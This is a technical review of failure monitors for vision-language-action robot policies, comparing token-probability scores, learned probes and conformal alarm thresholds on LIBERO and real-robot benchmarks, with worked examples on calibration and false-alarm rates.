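An autoregressive VLA computes a probability for every action token it generates. A monitor can use these probabilities with almost no extra computation, without sampling extra actions or storing features from past successes. Similar scores help flag unreliable text from language models, but token probabilities alone have predicted robot failures poorly.

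### From action tokens to a score

For each of an action's seven numbers in turn, OpenVLA computes a probability for each of 256 bins and usually picks the most probable one. Two measures of uncertainty are common. The *negative log-probability* of the chosen bin is

−log p(chosen bin),

and the *entropy* is

−Σ p(v) log p(v),

summed over all 256 bins v. As *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) points out, the first depends only on the chosen token, while entropy reflects the whole distribution. Each action yields seven values of either measure. *SAFE* takes their mean or their maximum, which makes four possible scores.

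Neither measure depends on how far apart the bins are. Suppose the range for sideways movement is 51.2 mm, so each bin is 0.2 mm wide. The table uses base-2 logarithms.

| Probabilities | Entropy | Negative log-probability | Standard deviation of the motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% on each of four neighbouring bins | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0.2 mm |
| 50% on 20 mm left, 50% on 20 mm right | 1 bit | 1 bit | 20 mm |

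In the first row, the robot moves almost the same way whichever bin it picks, yet both token scores are twice as high as in the second row, where its two options are to move in opposite directions.

Tokens can also change a lot in practice while the motion changes little. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, gave OpenVLA 20 rewordings of each instruction and compared its first action for each with its first action for the original wording. All six numbers that describe the gripper's motion matched in only 10% to 43% of cases, depending on the task suite, but the average difference was 1% to 2% of the range. The numbers that changed moved by roughly 8 to 12 bins.

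### Why the scores are weak

*SAFE* tested the four token scores on LIBERO-10. On OpenVLA, their AUROCs ranged from 0.44 to 0.54, which is about chance. On π0-FAST, they ranged from 0.47 to 0.61 on one group of tasks and from 0.58 to 0.69 on the other. The groups were the "seen" and "unseen" tasks for *SAFE*'s learned detectors, but token scores need no training, so the gap probably reflects which tasks fell into each group. Disagreement between successive action chunks did much better on the same π0-FAST episodes, with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.85.

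One explanation is that policies make confident errors. Token probabilities describe the policy's next action, not the chance that the task will succeed. After a missed grasp, the policy may still assign high probability to moving the empty gripper to the basket. Zollo and Zemel found that OpenVLA's confidence separated successes from failures best about halfway through an episode. The gap in confidence between successes and failures closed again near the end, and they note that a policy can have high confidence in its next action even when the task can no longer succeed.

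Averaging over time can hide brief spikes of uncertainty, but it cannot explain the poor results in *SAFE*'s evaluation, which used each episode's highest score. *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) averaged OpenVLA's entropy over whole LIBERO-10 episodes and got an AUROC of 0.47. Taking the highest value instead did even worse, because successful episodes also contain short, harmless spikes.

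When *SAFE* drew ten actions from OpenVLA and measured their variance, the AUROC rose to between 0.63 and 0.65, although the samples came from the same token probabilities. The variance of the gripper's open-or-close command alone reached 0.62 to 0.64, while position and rotation reached only 0.48 to 0.59. The distance between bins should matter little for a command with two settings, so the token scores more likely did worse because they average the gripper's useful signal with six weaker ones.

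Tang and colleagues address both kinds of pooling. They average entropy over a sliding window, weighting each of the seven numbers separately, and take the highest average. They also give more weight to steps where a number changes sign, which means the robot reverses direction. This method had the highest AUROC in three of four LIBERO suites, but tuning the weights requires recorded failures.

### Failure signatures in the motion

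Reversals can predict failure without token probabilities, so part of that improvement may come from the motion itself. In *How VLAs Fail Differently*, Gupta (2026) tested this kind of signal with SafeContract, a toolkit that reads only the commands sent to the robot. Gupta compared VQ-BeT, which chooses from a set of discrete action codes, with Diffusion Policy and ACT, which produce continuous actions. The table gives AUROCs for how well three measures separated failed episodes from successful ones.

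| Measure | VQ-BeT, PushT | Diffusion Policy, PushT | ACT, passing a cube between two arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of commands that reverse direction | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Jerk | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Speed-limit violations | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.52 |

VQ-BeT moved jerkily when it failed, which Gupta attributes to jumps between codes. Diffusion Policy moved more smoothly but stalled more often, with 117 stalled steps compared with one for VQ-BeT. Speed limits, a common safety check, were weak predictors of failure for either continuous policy.

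The comparison supports choosing a monitor to suit the policy, but it is too small to establish a general rule about discrete and continuous policies. It includes only one discrete policy, and ACT performed a different task from the other two. All the tests ran in simulation, and none used OpenVLA or π0. Gupta also computed each measure over the whole episode, so a high reversal rate could come mostly from a robot that was already stuck. That would make it less useful as a warning.

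### Good separation but frequent warnings

Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, looked for warnings of failure in OpenVLA's internal activations. Covering part of the camera image with a black rectangle reduced successes on five LIBERO-10 tasks from 57 to 17 in 100 episodes. They trained a linear probe on activations from layer 16 of the language model to recognise the steps shortly before a failure. Within the failed episodes, the probe separated the last 15 steps before failure from the others with an AUROC of 0.972. The variance of OpenVLA's actions under small image changes had an AUROC of 0.496.

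The probe still gave frequent warnings when the image was normal. Mahato and Ren set the threshold at the 95th percentile of step scores from normal-image episodes. On those same episodes, the probe averaged 3.3 separate warnings per episode, although warnings were active on only 2.6% of steps. This is another example of the problem with per-step limits. Some warnings may have been correct, because OpenVLA failed 43 of the 100 normal-image episodes in the main test.

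The AUROC of 0.972 probably overstates how well the probe would work on new episodes. Its training and test episodes used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed. If the software logged no specific mistake, it counted the time limit as the moment of failure, so the probe may partly be detecting that an episode is nearly over. When Mahato and Ren shifted the camera image instead of covering it, the same probe's AUROC was only 0.689.

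### Learning from the sequence of tokens

*INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) keeps π0-FAST's token values in order instead of pooling them. The values for each token are its entropy, its negative log-probability and two estimates computed from the network's raw outputs, one meant to capture ambiguity in the data and the other the model's lack of knowledge. A small transformer takes the values for one action chunk and predicts whether the robot needs help.

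One version learned from step labels, for which a person marked every step that did not contribute to the task. A second version learned only from whether each episode succeeded. The first test used 160 real-robot episodes under familiar conditions. The table counts individual steps.

| Method | Steps needing help that it caught | Requests for help that were justified |
|---|---|---|
| INSIGHT, step labels | 78% | 80% |
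| INSIGHT, episode outcomes | 19% | 85% |
| Entropy with a conformal threshold | 82% | 32% |

The conformal threshold here limits missed help requests, not false alarms. Karli and colleagues set it to miss at most 20% of the steps that needed help. It missed 18%, but about two-thirds of the requests it triggered were unnecessary, and it triggered at least one in every episode, including all the successful ones. INSIGHT with step labels requested help in 96% of failed episodes, but its reported accuracy implies that it also did so in roughly 40% of successful ones.

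The order of the tokens seems to contain useful information, but INSIGHT lost much of its advantage under new conditions. With objects moved or new ones added, the version with step labels caught only 43% of the steps that needed help. Its F1 score, which combines the two columns of the table, fell to 0.53, slightly below the entropy threshold's 0.56.

### Policies without token probabilities

Flow-matching policies such as π0 have no token probabilities, so a monitor needs another measure of confidence. *ReconVLA* (Chen, Lyu and Beksi, 2026) describes applying conformal prediction to action tokens, which suggests a set of plausible tokens. The renamed version, *SentryVLA* (Lyu, Chen and Beksi, 2026), instead bounds how far a sampled action chunk is from the one a human operator chose.

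The method first trains a network f to predict a high quantile of this distance d from the chunk x and the policy's features. On held-out samples, it computes the errors d − f(x) and takes their conformal quantile q. The bound for a new chunk is

U(x) = f(x) + q,

and d stays at or below U(x) with probability at least 1 − a, if the new sample is exchangeable with the held-out ones. For example, if f predicts 0.30 and q is 0.05, the bound is 0.35.

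SentryVLA samples several chunks and executes the one with the lowest bound. The conformal step does not affect this choice because q is the same for every chunk. The guarantee also covers one randomly sampled chunk, not the selected one, which may have been selected because f underestimated its distance. A chunk that passes an obstacle on the right also scores badly if the operator went left. SentryVLA detects failures with a separate Mahalanobis distance on the policy's features, so the conformal bound does not limit its false alarms.

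Lee and Har estimate uncertainty by making small random changes to the policy's weights. If the training data firmly determine the right action, slightly different versions of the policy should still agree on it. For a weight matrix W, they use

W + (σ/√d) A Bᵀ,

where A and B are narrow matrices of Gaussian random numbers, d is the number of inputs to W, and σ sets the size of the change. They run the original policy and four altered copies from the same starting noise. The failure score is the variance of the five predicted chunks, averaged over recent plans.

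The tests with altered objects and surroundings ran π0.5 on the LIBERO-PRO benchmark. They used the same thresholds, calibrated on standard LIBERO, for all 6,000 test episodes. The table averages the results over 12 suites.

| Score | AUROC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Changed weights | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Action-chunk entropy | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Variance of resampled plans | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| RND | 0.74 | 0.63 |
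| PCA with k-means | 0.63 | 0.57 |

Changing the weights gave a higher AUROC than resampling in all 12 suites, so it appears to add information that resampling misses. It did less consistently well against entropy, which had the higher AUROC in six suites. Balanced accuracy for the changed weights ranged from 0.61 to 0.91. The 5% limit on false alarms does not apply to any of these altered conditions.

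The method needs no training, but choosing σ requires some recorded failures. The best value was 0.6 in simulation and 0.1 on a real robot, where 0.3 reduced the AUROC to 0.40. In the final real-robot test, which replaced a green cup with a black one, RND had a balanced accuracy of 0.91, compared with 0.83 for the changed weights.

### A success probability is not an alarm threshold

Some researchers want the monitor to report the probability that the task will succeed. Such a probability is *calibrated* if, for every value c,

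P(success | reported confidence = c) = c.

If a monitor is calibrated, 80% of the episodes with 80% confidence should succeed. A conformal threshold instead limits the share of successful episodes that trigger an alarm, which calibration alone does not do. For example, if a perfectly calibrated monitor reports either 90% or 30% confidence and the robot stops below 50%, the share of successful episodes that trigger an alarm depends on how often the monitor reports 30%.

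| | Easy site | Hard site |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with 90% confidence | 900 | 500 |
| Episodes with 30% confidence | 100 | 500 |
| Episodes that would succeed | 840 | 600 |
| Of these, episodes stopped | 30 | 150 |
| False-alarm rate | 3.6% | 25% |

At both sites, 70% of alarms are correct, matching the calibrated confidence. But the false-alarm rate is seven times as high at the hard site. A conformal threshold calibrated at each site would limit the false-alarm rate, but the share of correct alarms could then differ between the sites.

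A monitor can also be calibrated without distinguishing successful episodes from failed ones. If a policy succeeds 83% of the time, a monitor that always reports 83% is calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5. Zollo and Zemel's results come close to this case. Before the first action, they averaged the probabilities of OpenVLA's chosen tokens and treated the average as the probability of success. On LIBERO-Spatial, this estimate had a Brier score (mean squared error against the outcomes) of 0.150. Averaging over 20 rewordings of the instruction reduced the score to 0.145. Always reporting the policy's actual success rate of 82.8% would have scored 0.142, slightly better than both.

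A standard correction, Platt scaling, replaces the confidence c with 1/(1 + exp(−αc − β)), where α and β are fitted to labelled successes and failures. If α is positive, the scores stay in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change and a constant conformal threshold gives the same alarms before and after. Zollo and Zemel also fitted a separate correction for each of the action's seven numbers, which can change the order. This reduced calibration error by almost 20% in some settings.

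*VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) estimates a success probability for flow-matching policies from their internal features. It gives every step in the successful demonstrations a random list of +1s and −1s and trains a network to predict the list from the features and the step number. If a pattern of features appears n times, the best prediction is the average of its n random lists, whose entries have a mean square of about 1/n. This mean square is the score, so a pattern seen once scores about 1 and one seen 100 times scores about 0.01. The score is therefore another measure of unfamiliarity. Platt scaling then turns the accumulated scores into a success probability, and is the only stage that uses failures.

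Godwin (2026), in *CalVLA*, instead retrained OpenVLA so that its token probabilities would reflect outcomes. The training pairs a step from a successful episode with one from a failed episode of the same task, at about the same fraction of the episode's length. With c⁺ and c⁻ as the average probabilities of the chosen tokens in the two steps, the loss is

[max(0, 0.2 − c⁺ + c⁻)]²,

which reaches zero once the successful step's confidence is higher by at least 0.2. On 100 test episodes from LIBERO-10, the AUROC of the least confident token's probability rose from 0.45 to 0.73. Godwin compared episodes at fixed steps, 130 and 260, so the result does not simply reflect the greater length of failed episodes.

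Retraining also changed how the robot acted, and average success fell from 58% to 55%. A linear probe on the unchanged policy reached an AUROC of 0.64, compared with 0.74 for the retrained policy's average token confidence. The 95% interval for that difference runs from −0.01 to 0.20, so retraining may offer no advantage over the probe. Godwin did not test an alarm threshold.

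## Probes trained on failures and their use on unseen tasks and environments

Monitors trained only on successes work poorly for VLAs because every episode of a new task looks unfamiliar, even when the policy succeeds. *SAFE* reports success rates as high as 80% to 90% on tasks from a VLA's training data and 30% to 60% on unseen tasks, so these monitors could interrupt many successful episodes.

A probe is a small network trained on recorded successes and failures to predict failure from the policy's internal features. Because it learns from examples of failure, it does not need to assume that anything unfamiliar is a failure. If failing episodes produce similar features across tasks, a probe trained on some tasks should also work on others.

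*SAFE* found mixed evidence that failures on different tasks produce similar features. When π0-FAST failed on LIBERO-10, its features moved into the same region regardless of the task, probably because the arm tended to swing into odd poses outside the camera's view. OpenVLA more often froze or shook in place, and its failures formed many small clusters. On a real robot with more varied tasks, a plot of the features showed no clear separation between successes and failures.

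### SAFE's two probes

Both probes use features from the policy's final layer, just before the policy produces action tokens or a velocity field. That layer gives several vectors at each step, and the probes use a single vector e_t that combines them, for example their average. The only labels are episode outcomes, so every step of a failed episode counts as a failure during training.

The simpler probe is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a basic neural network with no memory. At each step, it turns e_t into a number g(e_t), which a sigmoid function σ squeezes into the range from 0 to 1. The failure score is the running total,

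s_t = σ(g(e_1)) + … + σ(g(e_t)).

For one episode, the training loss is

Σ (t − s_t) if the robot failed, and Σ s_t if it succeeded,

summed over all steps. Training therefore pushes the score towards its maximum, t, in failures and towards zero in successes.

Early steps have the most influence on this loss. The output at step τ is included in the total at that step and at every later step, so it counts T − τ + 1 times in an episode of T steps. In a 100-step episode, the first step has 100 times the weight of the last. This weighting is awkward because the early steps of a failed episode are often still normal.

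The other probe is an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. Its score stays between 0 and 1 and does not accumulate. It uses the cross-entropy loss,

−Σ [y log s_t + (1 − y) log(1 − s_t)],

where y is 1 for a failed episode and 0 for a successful one. (The paper omits the leading minus sign, without which training would reward wrong answers.) Each step has equal weight.

The losses also treat ambiguous features differently. Suppose 40% of the episodes with a given feature vector at a given step end in failure. Cross-entropy is lowest when the LSTM outputs 0.4. The MLP's loss is linear in the MLP's output, so it is lowest when the MLP outputs 0, as if all those episodes would succeed.

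Both probes have one or two layers, typically train in under a minute and add less than a millisecond per step. *SAFE* sets the threshold with a functional conformal band, using successful episodes from the seen tasks.

### How well the scores rank new episodes

*SAFE* tested the probes on tasks absent from their training data.

| Test | Policy | Tasks | Unseen tasks | Episodes per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
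| LIBERO-10 | OpenVLA, π0-FAST, π0 | 10 | 3 | 50 |
| SimplerEnv | a reproduction of π0 | 4 on each of two robots | 1 on each robot | 100 |
| Real Franka arm | π0-FAST | 13 | 3 | 30 successes, 30 failures |

The evaluation repeated each test with different random choices of unseen tasks. It also controlled for episode length, because accumulated scores have an advantage when failures run longer. On LIBERO-10, it compared each task's episodes at the length of the shortest one. In the other tests, all episodes of a task ran for the same number of steps.

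The next table gives AUROCs on unseen tasks. The nearest-neighbour score uses cosine distance and had the best simulation average of the competing methods.

| Test | SAFE, MLP | SAFE, LSTM | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| π0 reproduction, SimplerEnv | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
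| Average in simulation | 0.780 | 0.770 | 0.739 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

Most of the MLP's lead comes from SimplerEnv, where each split had only one unseen task per robot. On LIBERO-10, the MLP averaged 0.757 and nearest neighbours averaged 0.748.

The nearest-neighbour score also used recorded failures, subtracting the distance to stored failures from the distance to stored successes. *SAFE* gave failures to the other feature-based scores, such as RND and logpZO, in a similar way. The lead of 0.041 therefore measures what a trained network adds over simpler uses of the same data, not the value of recorded failures.

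On the real arm, the MLP probe's AUROC fell from 0.87 on the ten tasks it was trained on to 0.64 on the three unseen tasks.

### Ranking can transfer when the threshold does not

A monitor carries over to a new task only if its score still ranks failures above successes and its threshold is still at the right level. AUROC measures only the ranking. In this invented example, the four successes on a familiar task give a threshold of 0.45 for a tolerated false-alarm rate of 20%. On the new task, every score shifts by the same constant.

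| Task | Highest scores in successes | Highest scores in failures | False alarms | Failures detected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.45 | 0.55, 0.60, 0.70 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 3 | 1 |
| New, scores 0.20 higher | 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 | 0.75, 0.80, 0.90 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 3 | 1 |
| New, scores 0.20 lower | 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 | 0.35, 0.40, 0.50 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 3 | 1 |

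The ranking is perfect in every row, but the same threshold either interrupts every success or misses most failures.

In the tests of *SAFE* on unseen tasks, the false-alarm rate stayed close to the chosen level for OpenVLA on LIBERO-10 and for SimplerEnv, but exceeded it in the other three settings. These included π0-FAST on LIBERO-10, where the AUROC was 0.80 or higher, so ranking failures above successes well did not ensure that the threshold kept false alarms at the chosen level.

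One possible cause is that *SAFE* calibrates on the same episodes it uses to tune the probe. This reuse tends to set the threshold too low, as with FIPER's RND threshold, although tuning alone may have only a small effect.

The larger problem is that the calibration episodes come from tasks in the probe's training data. A guarantee for new tasks would have to treat each task, not each episode, as one data point. The builder could calibrate on one successful episode from each of n tasks that the probe had never trained on, and assume that the next task is exchangeable with them. With seven tasks, the number of seen tasks on LIBERO-10, even setting the alarm threshold at the highest calibration score would only limit the false-alarm rate to 1/8, or 12.5%. A 5% limit needs at least 19 tasks. Using all 13 real-robot tasks would only lower the limit to 1/14, or 7.1%, and would leave none for training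 the probe. These limits would apply to the average over new tasks, so any one task could have a much higher rate.

### Recalibrating in each new setting

The most direct fix is to recalibrate on successes from the new setting. This generally helped in the real-robot tests by Xu and colleagues, where some scores had flagged nearly every success under the original bands. Recalibration was unnecessary in simulation, where bands calibrated with the camera in its usual place still worked after the camera was moved.

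Collecting those successes takes many attempts. When the towel started crumpled, Xu and colleagues used 17 successful episodes, four to compute the band's mean curve and 13 to set its height. The policy succeeded in about 58% of attempts there, so 17 successes take about 29 attempts, all run without a valid monitor. The 13 episodes used to set the height are still too few for a 5% limit.

The size of the improvement is uncertain. Xu and colleagues generally tested the original bands on 50 episodes per setting but the recalibrated ones on only 20. Recalibration can also make a monitor too tolerant, because a band that accepts slow or jerky successes may miss failures that begin the same way.

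### Training and calibrating on altered episodes

A builder can also try to anticipate changes in the scene or the instruction. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) made such changes, ran the policy again, and added the new episodes to the data for a *SAFE*-style probe. In simulation, they placed irrelevant objects in the scene or had ChatGPT reword the instruction. On a real Franka arm, they also used clutter, new objects and combinations of visual and language changes. They skipped simulated attempts in which the gripper's path nearly repeated one they had already collected.

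In the simulated test, Rajaprakash and colleagues trained and calibrated the probes on LIBERO-Spatial and evaluated them on 2,406 episodes from LIBERO-Plus. They report F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct. For π0, the probes detected nearly all failures, so the false-alarm rate can be calculated from F1 and the policy's 64% success rate.

| Tolerated false-alarm rate | Actual rate, original data only | Actual rate, altered episodes added to training and calibration |
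|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 20% | about 10% |
| 10% | about 27% | about 13% |
| 20% | about 33% | about 20% |
| 30% | about 40% | about 28% |

The altered episodes brought the rate much closer to its target, although it was still double the target at the strictest setting. Some of the gain may come simply from having more data. The original training set for π0 had only 16 failures. The altered episodes added 15 more and raised the number of successes available for calibration from 45 to 98. None of the four configurations in the main comparison added the same number of ordinary episodes instead of altered ones.

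The real-robot results were weaker. The table averages F1 over tolerated rates from 10% to 90%.

| Policy | Original data only | Altered episodes added | An alarm in every episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| π0-FAST | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

On this measure, both π0 monitors did worse than an alarm that always goes off. At a tolerated rate of 10%, their F1 scores were 0.17 and 0.30. Given how often the policy failed in this test, they can have detected at most 23% and 41% of failures. Rajaprakash and colleagues also trained a probe entirely in simulation and calibrated it on altered real episodes. Its average F1 was 0.52, compared with 0.48 for a probe trained and calibrated only on real data. Both are below 0.73, which is what an alarm that always goes off scored in the main test.

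F1 was generally lower when Rajaprakash and colleagues added new lighting, tabletop textures, passive sentences and negated phrasing than when they used only extra objects and rewordings.

They acknowledge that their method does not restore the conformal guarantee under arbitrary changes. A weaker limit holds if the new site matches the altered episodes exactly. If altered episodes make up a share q of the successes in the calibration mix, their false-alarm rate can be at most a/q, because the threshold limits the average rate over the mix to a. With half the successes from altered episodes and a = 5%, the limit is 10%.

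### Correcting the threshold for a shift

If the builder knows how the mix of episodes has changed, *weighted conformal prediction* can adjust the threshold. Each calibration success gets a weight w_i, which says how much more common that kind of success is at the new site. If M_i is the highest score in success i, the threshold is the smallest η for which

(sum of w_i over successes with M_i ≤ η) / (w_1 + … + w_n + w_{n+1}) ≥ 1 − a,

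where w_{n+1} is the weight of the new episode. With equal weights, this gives the ordinary conformal threshold.

For example, suppose 100 calibration successes are split evenly between tasks A and B, and every B success scores higher than every A success. At the new site, 90% of successes are from B, so each B success has a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and each A success has a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. With a = 5%, the ordinary threshold is the fifth-highest score, which gives false alarms in 5/51 of B's successes, or 8.8% of all successes at the new site. For a new B episode, the weighted threshold is the second-highest score, which lowers the overall false-alarm rate to 3.5%.

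This correction assumes that only the mix of successes has changed, and that the scores for each kind of success still have the same distribution. It cannot help with a task that has no calibration successes, because its weight and the threshold would both be infinite. The weights are also hard to estimate, because they depend on comparing successes at the new site with calibration successes, and unlabelled recordings from the new site include failures.

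*Adaptive conformal prediction* needs no model of the shift, but it needs feedback. The builder starts with a_1 = a and updates the working rate after each successful episode j:

a_{j+1} = a_j + γ(a − e_j),

where e_j is 1 if the episode raised an alarm and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. Adding up the updates over J successes gives

average false-alarm rate = a + (a_1 − a_{J+1})/(γJ).

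The working rate cannot fall much below zero, because at zero the monitor stops raising alarms and the working rate rises again. With a = γ = 5%, the false-alarm rate over the first 100 successes is therefore at most about 7%, no matter how the scores have shifted.

The monitor achieves this by raising fewer alarms after a false one. One false alarm cuts the working rate from 5% to 0.25%. At that rate, a finite threshold requires at least 399 successful calibration episodes. With fewer, the monitor raises no alarms for a while, even if the robot is failing. Updating the rate also requires knowing whether a flagged episode would have succeeded, so the robot must sometimes continue after an alarm. Xu and colleagues suggest adjusting the tolerated rate during operation as future work.

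### Finding the failure within an episode

A score that shifts less between tasks would reduce the need for such corrections. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* traces part of the problem to how *SAFE* labels steps. If a robot grasps a carrot correctly and then misses the bowl, *SAFE* labels the correct grasp as a failure too. *FailureSpot* has people label a few episodes in more detail, but *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* uses only episode outcomes.

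Its probe is an LSTM with two training losses. One compares the highest score in a failed episode, F, with the highest score in a successful one, S:

max(0, m − F + S),

where m is the required gap. Only the peaks matter, so the normal steps of a failed episode can keep low scores. The other loss looks within a failed episode for the step where the score rises most, and treats it as the failure onset. It then requires the average score from that step onwards to exceed the earlier average by a set margin.

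Suppose a failed episode scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8, and a successful one peaks at 0.3. With m = 1, the first loss is 1 − 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.5, so training continues to widen the gap between the peaks. The failed episode's score rises most at the third step, averaging 0.15 before that step and 0.75 from it onward. The difference of 0.6 exceeds a margin of 0.5, so the second loss is zero.

With scores between 0 and 1 and m = 1, the first loss reaches zero only when every success has a maximum score of 0 and every failure has a maximum score of 1. Training therefore pushes the scores of successes from all tasks towards the same low level. If successes on new tasks also score this low, the same threshold should work for them.

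The next table gives balanced accuracy on unseen tasks, with thresholds calibrated on seen tasks. The results therefore depend on both the ranking and the threshold. They are averages over tolerated false-alarm rates of 15%, 20% and 25%. VLABench is another simulated benchmark, and the real-robot tests used an xArm 6.

| Test | Hide-and-Seek | SAFE, MLP | SAFE, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
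| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| π0.5, VLABench | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| π0.5, real robot, cubes | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| π0.5, real robot, kitchen | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.60 |

On the seen cube tasks, the MLP scored 0.99, slightly above Hide-and-Seek's 0.97, so Hide-and-Seek's advantage there was in transfer.

For π0 on LIBERO-10, *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* also gives plain accuracy. The two measures and the policy's success rate together determine the false-alarm and detection rates. The estimates below assume that the overall 84% success rate applies to both seen and unseen tasks.

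| Score | False alarms, seen → unseen | Failures detected, seen → unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Hide-and-Seek | 6% → 7% | 83% → 85% |
| SAFE, MLP | 6% → 10% | 80% → 70% |
| SAFE, LSTM | 11% → 51% | 66% → 73% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14% → 55% | 71% → 82% |

The tolerated rate of interrupted successes averaged 20%. All four scores stayed below that rate on seen tasks, but the LSTM and the Mahalanobis distance interrupted about half of the successes on unseen tasks. Hide-and-Seek's rate hardly changed. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* says that exchangeability holds only approximately between seen and unseen tasks. The approximation can apparently be good enough for one score and poor for another on the same benchmark.

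Further tests support the view that labelling every step reduces accuracy. When the same kind of probe was trained to separate all steps of failed episodes from all steps of successful ones, balanced accuracy fell by about 19 points for both OpenVLA and π0. Comparing peaks without the second loss gave most of the benefit, reaching 0.83 for OpenVLA and 0.86 for π0. Adding the second loss raised these to 0.84 and 0.89.

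On unseen tasks with π0, the functional band had a balanced accuracy of 0.89, compared with 0.70 for a constant conformal threshold. With OpenVLA, both scored 0.83.

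## What calibrating on successes alone leaves unguaranteed

A monitor that raises an alarm in a random 5% of episodes meets a 5% limit on false alarms but detects only 5% of failures. Meeting the limit therefore doesn't restrict how many failures a monitor misses. Detecting more than 5% of failures depends on how failed episodes differ from successful ones, and a calibration set of successes contains no information about those differences.

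### Why successes cannot limit missed failures

Suppose a robot has to pick up a red cup, and the failure score is the difference between the gripper's opening and its average opening in earlier successes. At one site, the robot fails by missing the cup, so the gripper closes completely and the monitor detects every failure. At another site, it fails by picking up a blue cup of the same width. Those failures get the same scores as successes, so the monitor detects only 5% of them.

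The successful episodes at the two sites could be identical. A method that uses only those episodes would then set the same threshold at both, and the highest detection rate it could guarantee without knowing the site is 5%. A score that also used the cup's colour would catch the second kind of failure, but it could still miss a third kind that changes neither width nor colour.

The general rule is

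detection rate ≤ false-alarm rate + d,

where d is the total variation distance between failed and successful episodes as the monitor observes them. It is 0 if the two look the same and 1 if they never overlap. Estimating d requires failed episodes.

A builder can avoid collecting failures only by assuming something about them. For example, flagging the least probable observations gives the highest possible detection rate if failures are spread evenly across all possible observations. Many scores for unfamiliar observations rely on something like this assumption, which is wrong for the blue cup. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves that, for classifiers, one algorithm can learn to detect many kinds of unfamiliar data only if the data meet certain conditions. That problem is similar to detecting failures because the method has to recognise something absent from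 its training examples.

Detection can vary widely under the same false-alarm limit. Sentinel's action score caught nearly all erratic failures but fewer than half of the steady ones. Agia and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal guarantee on detecting failures, and that one would require calibrating on both successful and failed episodes. Agia repeats the point in the 2026 thesis.

### Why builders still use successes

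Failures of a good policy are slow to collect. TurboVLA fails in 2.4% of episodes on standard LIBERO, so it would need about 4,200 episodes to produce 100 failures. On a real robot, each failure can also damage something or require a person to reset the scene. Successes accumulate while developers test the policy in conditions where they expect it to work.

A builder can provoke failures instead, but these may differ from the ones that occur in normal use. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied two VLAs that rarely failed on LIBERO, so they partly blocked the camera's view in half of the episodes to get enough failures. One policy then failed in 110 of 500 episodes and the other in 169.

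Policies can fail in many ways, which is another reason to calibrate on successes. The limit on false alarms depends only on successful episodes, so it still holds when the policy fails in a new way. A detection guarantee based on recorded failures doesn't cover new kinds of failure.

### A 95% threshold does not mean a 95% chance of failure

The conformal threshold limits the probability of an alarm given a success, so an alarm "at 95% confidence" does not mean a 95% chance that the robot is failing. The person responding needs to know the probability of a failure given an alarm, which also depends on what fraction of failures the monitor detects and, as the earlier TurboVLA example showed, on how often the policy fails.

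Suppose 50 of 1,000 episodes fail, and the monitor detects 80% of failures with a 5% false-alarm rate. It raises 40 correct alarms and 47.5 false ones on average, so an alarm is right 46% of the time. In general,

P(failure given an alarm) = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F),

where π is the share of episodes that fail, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate. The table uses F = 5% throughout.

| Episodes that fail | Correct alarms, 80% detection | Correct alarms, random monitor |
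|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 1% |
| 5% | 46% | 5% |
| 20% | 80% | 20% |
| 58% | 96% | 58% |

Agia and colleagues' claim that a low false-alarm rate ensures that "any warnings are likely failures" holds only if failures are common enough and the monitor detects enough of them. In their Close Box test, the policy failed in 9% of episodes with familiar boxes and 59% with new sizes. The detection and false-alarm rates they report imply that about 62% of the action score's alarms were correct with familiar boxes and 95% with new sizes. The monitor was equally sensitive in both cases, but failures were more common with new sizes.

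Stricter thresholds make alarms more reliable, but they require more calibration data and would probably lower the detection rate. If 5% of episodes fail, the false-alarm rate would have to drop to 0.47% for 90% of alarms to be correct, even if the detection rate stayed at 80%. A conformal threshold at that level needs at least 213 successful calibration episodes.

### Setting a threshold from failures

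With recorded failures, the builder can reverse the rank argument to limit missed detections. Let b be the tolerated share of missed failures and m the number of failed calibration episodes. The builder computes

r = ⌊b(m + 1)⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down, and raises an alarm when the score reaches the r-th smallest of the failures' highest scores. By the same reasoning as for successes, the monitor misses a new failure with a probability of at most r/(m + 1) ≤ b, provided the new failure is exchangeable with the recorded ones. A 5% limit therefore needs at least 19 failures, the same as the number of successes needed for a 5% limit on false alarms.

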